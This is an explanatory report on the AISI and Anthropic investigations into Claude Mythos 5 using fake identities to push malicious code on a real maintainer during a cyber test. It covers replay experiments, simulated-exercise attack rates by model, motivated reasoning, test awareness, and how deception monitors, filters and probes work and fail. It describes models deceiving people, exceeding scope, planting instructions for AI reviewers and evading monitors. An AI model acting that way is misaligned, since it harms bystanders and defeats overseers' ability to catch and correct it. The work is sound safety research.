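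OpenAI gave a more practical response, saying it would review its procedures for third-party testing, especially for high-risk evaluations. The review is to cover how OpenAI assesses requests for internet access and when a test must stop. In doing this, OpenAI recognises that a developer shares responsibility when it gives an outside tester a model without its usual filters. It can, for example, require a live monitor as a condition of such access instead of relying on each tester to install one.

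### What AISI has changed

In August, AISI announced that it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges and require staff to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default. The finer controls should let agents download tools but not open accounts or write to people. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker can contact anybody, but AISI hopes to keep most of what the tests need.

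AISI also said it was introducing the live monitoring that this test had lacked. It will assume in future tests that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and it is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved within the rules.

AISI was also reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. It had seen nothing like this before, but nobody had watched the earlier runs live either, so until the review is done, that is weak evidence that nothing similar had happened.

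On 1 October, two months after the disclosure, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the rebuilding work that remained. It has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

In September, AISI reported on simulated tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. It found such activity more often than in earlier OpenAI models. Simulation protects people like Demir because the messages never leave the test machine. But the results are harder to interpret because a model may recognize that it is being tested.

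## What replaying the incident showed about why the model deceived

The July transcripts contained everything that Mythos 5 wrote to Demir and the maintainer, but a single run can't show what would have made the model stop. Investigators can look for that with a replay experiment. They restart the model from a point in a recorded run, change some of its information, and see whether it acts differently. AISI and Anthropic each published such a study on 23 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", which is much blunter than the company's earlier remark about permissive test conditions.

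XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared and newer models far less so, but that the organisations disagree on why. Both studies mostly count attacks rather than lies, but this kind of attack depends on disguise because it fails if the victim knows what the code does.

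### Editing the model's notes

A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running the agent has it periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's full report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to change what the model knew.

The researchers began the replay when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious update. They edited the summary, then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it who the maintainer was and what the exercise allowed. Nothing reached the real internet because Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, simulated the tools. It wrote realistic replies to each command, using the original transcript where it could.

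Each of the 16 possible edits made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They included statements that the account had existed long before the exercise, that it was not an authorised target, that the attack would affect real people, and that the attack would not lead to the flag, the piece of data the agent was looking for. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each even number of edits from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

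In every run, including those with none of the 16 edits, the researchers also reworded the summary to remove a misleading label. Mythos 5's original notes had called the people it was targeting "personas", and the new wording was neutral. The AI Village's o3 had a similar problem when it wrote invented placeholders into its notes and later treated them as real. A misleading label can affect everything an agent does afterwards, because each new stretch of work starts from the notes. But the label can't explain why Mythos 5 continued the attack in the replays, because the researchers had already removed it.

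### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 86%.

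The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs and continued in the other 3. Sixteen statements about the maintainer had not stopped any attacks, even though one of them put the maintainer outside the authorised targets. A direct order like this in July's instructions might well have prevented the episode, but AISI could not have relied on it.

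The edited summaries had a weakness. They still listed the attack among the next steps, because Mythos 5 had planned it before the point where the researchers intervened. The model therefore read that the maintainer was a real bystander and, further down, how to attack them. Some of its persistence may come from following its own plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 started from the same notes and never attacked.

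Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only exception. The finding depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three of them (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

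Models that did stop usually did not undo what Mythos 5 had already done to the maintainer. Stopping only partly helps the victim, because a deceptive message can keep misleading people after its author stops writing.

In its July study of cheating, AISI had already seen a gap between what a model said and what it did. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol usually rejected unauthorised actions when asked about them but still carried some out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trains its models. If they are right, a developer that checks a model's honesty by questioning it will overestimate how honest the model is.

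### Reasons that all pointed one way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave reasons. They identified 15 types of reason that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of its answers, was the presence of CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that programmers keep in a project for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, or as bait planted by the exercise's designers. But a human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file, so its presence doesn't show whether the maintainer is a person or an AI agent.

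Some of the other reasons were circular. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person it was attacking must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the person was the intended solution. In 12%, it cited the computer's clock, which showed 2026, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret these answers as motivated reasoning in favour of continuing the task. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. All the invalid reasons also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was a real person, and a model that said so had good evidence available and little need for bad arguments. The count of invalid reasons therefore partly reflects how often models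 answered wrongly. Opus 5, one of the models under test, did the counting.

The researchers got better evidence by questioning Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, the model said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking them would help with its task. What it had learned did not justify this. Opus 5 reviewed the results of the model's commands and judged that in 18 runs they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in six they were inconclusive, and in one they supported a link.

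A person who has put a lot of work into a doubtful project may drift in the same way. But language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, which could produce the same drift without anything like a motive.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in September, when it studied a separate incident. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during one of the company's own hacking tests. Anthropic showed each piece of output from that run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely to read the output as coming from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. The evidence and the model were the same, so being in the middle of the task changed the interpretation.

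### Whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, it made a serious factual mistake but did not knowingly attack a stranger. In July, Anthropic used a similar argument to defend its models over its own incidents, but later withdrew the claim. A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that this defence needed better thinking about what a model believes when it engages in motivated reasoning.

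The replays are strong evidence that a sincere belief that the maintainer was simulated did not cause the deception. Under the definition that Sahbane, Ward and Åslund use, a belief must affect what an agent does. Mythos 5 acted the same after reading that the maintainer was real, so by that definition it believed neither that the maintainer was simulated, whatever it wrote, nor that the maintainer was real.

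The comparison is limited because the model's answers and its actions came from separate runs. A direct question makes a model consider possible harm, which it may never do while working on a hard technical problem. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. When a model never reasoned about the victim, its behavior is better described as reckless than as the result of biased reasoning. Anthropic identified both problems in its own incidents.

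Anthropic also replayed the PyPI incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. In the original run, it had sometimes responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. AISI's 16 edits also look fairly unambiguous, so the two results are not fully consistent, possibly because Mythos 5 gives less weight to a sentence in its notes than to something it discovers itself.

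Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This is especially hard to explain as simple confusion, because a confused model would have no obvious reason to answer differently in private, although many small changes of wording can affect a model's answers. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations and found weak signs that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

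Two other models in Anthropic's incidents made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded that it was working inside a copy of the entire internet, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. This looks like a sincere error, but in most replays the model kept attacking.

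### A hundred simulated exercises

Replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so AISI created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. The model began each exercise with a summary of failed attempts to reach the target. The researchers recorded whether the model then turned to outsiders, such as the maintainer of an open-source project, and how far it went.

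They divided an attack into stages. In the early stages, the model investigated an outsider or developed an attack, but had not yet affected anybody. The next stages were creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and attempting to deliver malicious code. The table gives the share of runs that reached the delivery stage, and the main reason models gave in their chain of thought when they stopped earlier.

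| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
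| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models that scored zero, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking an outsider was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would not work. GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring, because a slightly easier target or a more skilful successor could change it.

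The middle stages of this test come closest to measuring deception. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%. It sometimes delivered code without approaching a reviewer, so its delivery rate was slightly higher than 6%. The other models' rates for the two stages were closer together. Opus 4.8 also reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so it may have set up identities that it never had the chance to use. Counting only infected computers would give a rate of 8%, but a maintainer who has to work out which contributors are real would be more concerned about the 27%.

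AISI had published slightly lower figures for the OpenAI models in September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra had completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance could explain differences this small, since a rate of 32% in 300 runs has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The October figures also count attempted deliveries, some of which may not have been completed attacks.

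A bigger problem with Astra's result is that the model usually recognised that its surroundings were not real. Researchers call this simulation awareness, a term that also covers a false belief that something is simulated. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, so Järviniemi and colleagues excluded Astra from their main replay findings. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Astra's reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs where it attacked.

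The researchers argue that evaluators should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. They cite OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. That share is small, but it is dangerous for a model doing a real job to believe wrongly that nobody can get hurt.

### Whether impossible tasks caused it

The exercises also help test whether AISI provoked the behaviour by setting impossible tasks. In July, some of the prompts prohibited access to the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 received these flawed instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. The flaw therefore affected the model's behaviour. In the most serious run, the model also tried permitted methods first and turned to the maintainer after those failed.

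Frustration alone doesn't explain the deception well. All eight models in the simulated exercises started from a record of failure, yet their delivery rates ranged from 60% to zero. Anthropic had found similar variation in September, in an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Difficulty seems to create an opportunity for the behaviour, but models differ in how often they take it.

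All of these results come from hacking exercises with the usual filters switched off. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for attacks on strangers, but the underlying habit of rationalising may be more widespread. Anthropic also reports that in a simulated business, a test that involved no hacking, Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing after earlier calling it unethical.

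### Anthropic's replays of the same run

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in which the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious, it attacked the maintainer. The other eight show that inventing Lena Brandt was not its only deception. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of Anthropic's findings, the model tried in five of them to plant instructions for an AI it expected to review its code, and it also published a fake payment confirmation page to spread malware.

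Anthropic replayed the main run from a point before the attack began. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is compatible with AISI's finding that Mythos 5 continued every time, because AISI tested a later decision, when the model was about to submit the code. At that point, Mythos 5 went ahead whatever AISI added to its notes, until AISI told it outright not to attack.

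How early a model recognises the harm seems to matter for the same reason. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early made attacks less common, but an attack that had begun almost never stopped. In the original run, Mythos 5 continued until it had used up its allowance of text. A warning is therefore likely to help most at the start of a task. By the time a stranger objects, as Demir did, the agent may already be committed to the attack and may treat the objection as another obstacle.

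The two investigations were separate, although Kumari calls them a joint review. They were not fully independent, because the teams worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. The teams also began with similar ideas. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already named motivated reasoning as one of the problems behind the summer's incidents. The teams' agreement on motivated reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than if each had discovered it independently.

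### Better training or recognising the test

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in both studies. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI replies that the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

AISI looked for signs that a model suspected its alignment was being tested, not just its hacking skill. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of the simulated exercises, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models were much better at this. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's transcripts from the replays and found that suspecting such a test generally led it not to attack. They therefore can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the model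 believed it was doing ordinary work.

Evaluation awareness therefore distorts these results in the opposite direction from simulation awareness, so Astra's 32% may be too high and Opus 5.5's zero may be too low.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for its side. In September, it reported that adding more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Because Anthropic controls the training, it can change one part and measure the effect, which AISI cannot do. But this experiment measured how models reason about evidence, not whether they attack or deceive anyone. The same training could also teach a model to recognise the kind of exercise researchers use to test it.

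Anthropic's figures are another reason for caution, because they show that a model can look almost perfectly safe in one test and quite dangerous in another. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time in Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution, but attempted delivery in 1% or less of AISI's simulated exercises. The tests used different tasks and different definitions of harm, so neither figure is wrong. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

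A better test would directly reduce a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have already done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test that Lynch and colleagues cite. Doing the same with Opus 5.5 in AISI's exercises would show more than reading its reasoning again. If its attack rate stayed near zero, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

AISI and Anthropic also give different accounts of where motivated reasoning comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps to finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it, though they admit that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but they did not become more common during training. It concludes that its training exercises do not directly reward the habit, and it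 could not identify a single root cause. These findings weaken the simplest version of AISI's idea, although training could still preserve the habit without strengthening it. Motivated reasoning also makes a model harder to monitor, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept its excuses.

### METR's review

AISI designed the test that went wrong, and Anthropic trained the model that misbehaved, so each had an interest in how the investigation turned out. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR, the outside evaluator AISI named in August, for an independent review. That review does not appear to have been published yet, and XenoSpectrum still described it as forthcoming on 25 October, two days after the other studies appeared.

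METR also has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's own four incidents, including the PyPI upload. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. Similar access would be valuable for the AISI case, because the main open questions are about training and AISI had little information about that. METR could also have people check a sample of the transcripts that Opus 5 classified. This would take little work and would show how much the published percentages depend on using one Anthropic model to judge the others.

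## How developers monitor agents for deception, and what the monitors miss

AISI and Anthropic had almost three months to study the July transcripts, and the worst behaviour was in only a few of them. Developers can't study every transcript that closely. After Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from its tests and training. A simple scan picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

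The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A search that late lets a company notify the people affected, but it can't prevent the incident. Routine monitoring also uses checks that take little compute to decide what deserves a closer look, but it is meant to find problems much sooner.

### From a transcript to a person who can act

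A monitor that receives only the furniture shop agent's email promising delivery on Tuesday has nothing to compare the promise with. The tool log would show the March date, and the chain of thought might include a sentence about avoiding a cancellation.

In most current systems, the monitor is another language model with written instructions, which might be to check whether the agent told anyone something that its own records contradict. A vaguer instruction, such as to check whether the agent did anything wrong, covers more kinds of behaviour but also leads the monitor to flag more harmless oddities. The monitor returns a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest work.

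Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the company's offline monitoring, which checked its staff's use of Claude after the fact. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the traffic. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also read what the agent was responding to, but only for a sample of exchanges and for everything the first monitor had flagged.

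A second stage removed common false alarms and summarised the most worrying cases that remained. Researchers reviewed about 50 runs a week by hand. If they found something strange, they reported it on the company's internal Slack, where staff decided how much effort to put into it. They might undo the damage, search for similar actions, add a safeguard or change the training. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. Giving one customer a wrong delivery date would probably fall into that group.

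Each of these steps can miss real cases. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise, in which staff play the attacker, into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. In ordinary use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't forward them, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for sabotage. Anthropic admitted in August that human reviewers had made the same kind of mistake, sometimes dismissing correct flags as false alarms when its automated checks flagged faulty training exercises.

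The monitor's measured accuracy varied widely between tests. The version that read only the agent's output flagged 96% of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden task alongside the one the user gave them. It flagged 72% of single pieces of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic had a model write for the test. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system, and the fuller monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to find that strategy without being told about it. That judgement is plausible for the model Anthropic was assessing, but a more capable successor would need a new assessment.

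Although the system looked mainly for sabotage, it did surface several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

The best-known figures on deception in ordinary use come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. This definition covers an agent that reports tests it never ran, but it wouldn't cover the policy that Cursor's support bot made up unless the bot's reasoning indicated that the policy didn't exist.

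OpenAI ran a monitor over the chains of thought in a large set of conversations chosen to represent real traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, the older model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

These percentages mix minor cases with serious ones. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, failing to cite sources when instructed to, and many of those conversations had no relevant sources to cite. OpenAI attributes the general improvement to training in which it gave the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

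Deception rates were much higher in tests built around tasks the models couldn't complete than in realistic conversations. When OpenAI gave the models impossible coding jobs, it classified 17% of GPT-5's responses and 47% of o3's as deceptive. When it asked about an image it had removed, the rates were 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3. Most users don't ask about missing images, but those who give an agent a job it can't finish are in a similar position to the testers.

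### Why most flags can be false

A monitor's precision depends on how common deception is in the material it checks, so the 81% precision of OpenAI's monitor, or about four correct flags in five, may not hold elsewhere. Suppose an operator checks a million conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are deceptive. A monitor with 84% recall catches 840 and misses 160. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 honest conversations, it raises another 9,990 flags. Only 840 of its 10,830 flags are then correct, a precision of about 8%. The same monitor would reach 81% if nearly 5% of the conversations were deceptive.

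A second filter can remove many false flags, but it also discards some correct ones. Anthropic's second stage removed 95% of the flags it received and kept four of the five planted transcripts. Five transcripts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but as an illustration, the table shows what happens if the second filter keeps 80% of the correct flags and removes 95% of the false ones.

| Out of a million conversations | One monitor | With a second filter |
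| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive conversations caught | 840 | 672 |
| Deceptive conversations missed | 160 | 328 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 8% | About 57% |

The number of missed cases has doubled, and someone still has to read almost 1,200 flagged conversations. At 50 a week, that would take more than five months.

False alarms become more likely as runs get longer. If a monitor scores every step separately and wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Operators can require several flags before anyone reviews a run, but then they are more likely to miss a single lie in an otherwise honest run.

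The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's 2.1% hard to interpret. If the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and never flagged an honest one, the true rate of deception would be 2.5%. If it also flagged 1% of honest responses, the true rate would be about 1.3%, and if it flagged 2% of them, only about 0.1%. The precision estimate is evidence against the lowest of these figures, but only if the dataset behind it resembled real traffic. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because o3's rate is higher under all three assumptions, provided the monitor has the same error rates on both models.

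### Monitors that can stop an action

Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after they happen, so it can't undo a message already sent to a stranger. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that runs during tests and looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a similar classifier to some of its training, modified so that the model would not learn to evade it.

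OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and the system pages people who can stop a job. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these requirements. Its account of the path to Astra's release says it had earlier paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, partly to expand monitoring. OpenAI now also runs a version of this monitoring when customers use Astra with tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant computing power.

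This change matters because customers' agents are the ones that write to other people. An operator can give its monitor details about its business, but the developer's monitor works even when a careless operator, like MJ Rathbun's, has no monitor of its own.

False alarms matter more in a live system because each one interrupts somebody's work, which is one reason to limit what a live monitor checks for. Anthropic's new classifier checks for agents leaving the test environment, but an agent can lie to someone without leaving it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the message from "Lena Brandt" might not have counted as an escape.

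Anthropic's guidance for outside testers fits that case better. Anthropic asks them to run a monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to tell the monitor what the exercise permits. If a run goes beyond that, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. A monitor with these instructions would only have to detect that the agent was writing to a real project outside the exercise, not whether Lena Brandt's endorsement was a lie.

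### Testing the monitors on the summer's incidents

In September, Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts from three of its own incidents: the PyPI upload by Mythos 5 and the attacks by Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

Anthropic says its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but gives no detection rate. It describes three other systems in more detail. The cyber classifiers, which come with its released models, block hacking. Auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code, checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. The offline monitor was a newer version of the one in the April report and ran on Opus 4.8.

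| System | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the run, thanks to the model's own comments on the harm |

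The offline monitor's result on Mythos 5 is the most worrying. In April, an earlier version of the monitor had flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the Mythos 5 result, but together they suggest that the monitor was about as likely to flag an attack on a public software repository as ordinary traffic. The monitor treated the activity as permitted because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

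When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the agent's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. It did worse when it could also see the reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, seeing the reasoning usually helped. In a section added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better across 24 test environments than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

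Developers can't simply withhold the reasoning from monitors, because a monitor that never reads it would probably have missed the internal research model's run. The offline monitor flagged that run because the model's reasoning acknowledged the harm it had caused. Nothing in the instructions, actions or results set off a flag. But a monitor that always reads the reasoning would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Running the monitor both ways and reviewing anything either version flags should catch more, though it would cost more and raise more false alarms. Anthropic says it is working to make its offline monitoring less vulnerable to biased reasoning, and has meanwhile added another classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

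Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its released products would have added protection that the tests lacked. This is convincing for the cyber classifiers, which triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of each transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. One flag is enough to end a session. The other safeguards performed less consistently. Auto mode failed to block most of the research model's actions, possibly because it had been instructed to allow normal hacking exercises.

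The September tests did not include the AISI case. The cyber classifiers would probably have stopped that run at the start because AISI had also told the agent to hack, so the result would not have shown whether the classifiers can detect deception.

It is less clear how well the offline monitor would have worked. Mythos 5 also argued in AISI's test that the maintainer was simulated, so its reasoning could have misled the monitor in the same way. But the transcript contained the agent's malicious code and its later public assurance that the code was harmless. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with its messages could have found this contradiction without reading the agent's reasoning, whereas AISI's alert depended on an unusual network connection.

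### Runs without a monitor and reasoning that sounds innocent

Monitors miss any deception that happens where they aren't running. Anthropic's offline system in April did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, although Anthropic kept records that it could search later. On 31 August, the company acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

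Monitoring more runs can catch more deception than making the monitor more accurate. A monitor that catches 90% of the deceptive runs it reads, but reads only half of them, catches 45% overall. Raising its accuracy to 95% would increase that to 47.5%, while reading every run would increase it to 90%. Cost is probably what keeps developers from reading every run. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) suggest cost as a likely reason nobody was already monitoring the agents behind the recent incidents, though they say they can't be sure.

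A monitor may receive only a summary of a model's reasoning, and an operator who uses somebody else's model may have only a summary from the start. Anthropic's researchers see summaries before they open a full transcript, and an agent's own notes on a long task are summaries too. A summary can leave out an important detail, which is probably how o3's memory lost the note that its data were invented. It can also change what the model says next. Anthropic interrupted the PyPI run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never answered yes just before the run's second summary, but it answered yes about 40% of the time just after, although its real situation was the same.

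Reasoning can also be complete and still sound innocent. In the PyPI case, the monitor was reading motivated reasoning, which was a stream of excuses. A model may also leave out the incriminating part. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

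OpenAI's summary says that Astra's monitorability "has decreased", while the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls this a "substantial decrease". Gizmodo also notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". GPT-5's reasoning model was somewhat easier to monitor than o3, so newer models aren't always harder to monitor.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

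That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because fewer flags could mean either that Astra behaves better or that it writes less of what a monitor would flag. A drop in monitorability makes the second explanation more likely. Human reviewers could help distinguish between these explanations by examining a random sample of unflagged runs and comparing what each agent did with what it reported. This would be slow, but it wouldn't depend on the model's reasoning being candid.

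Developers also have to avoid training models to hide their reasoning. If training rewards or punishes the contents of the chain of thought, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced this to several configuration errors. It has since added technical measures to make this less likely.

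### Detectors that read internal activations

When a model's written reasoning is unreliable, developers can use probes, which read its internal activations. *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026 by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, avoids the shortage of labelled examples that worried Smith and colleagues by setting a narrower goal. Its probes look for statements that the model believes to be false, without assessing whether it intended to deceive.

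The dataset, called FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a knowing falsehood. Earlier text in each transcript shows what is true, so the researchers didn't have to guess what a particular model believed. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a question added at the end. For example, after a true or false answer, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies yes or no. Others come from deception games, from models under pressure to lie, and from assistants that misreport what their tools did. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using Claude Fable 5's judgement as the standard.

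To check an agent, the researchers use a probe that measures whether a denial looks like a lie in the model's activations. They pause after each action and insert a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They also write the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores for the two. The most elaborate of the four probe designs is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers of the model, across all the tokens of the final exchange.

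Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents with a hidden side task. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The best probes reached 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, a similar benchmark. The strongest text monitors that saw only the agent's actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gain is small, but the probes also take far less compute to run, which could make it practical to check every run instead of a sample. The results improved as the researchers added training data.

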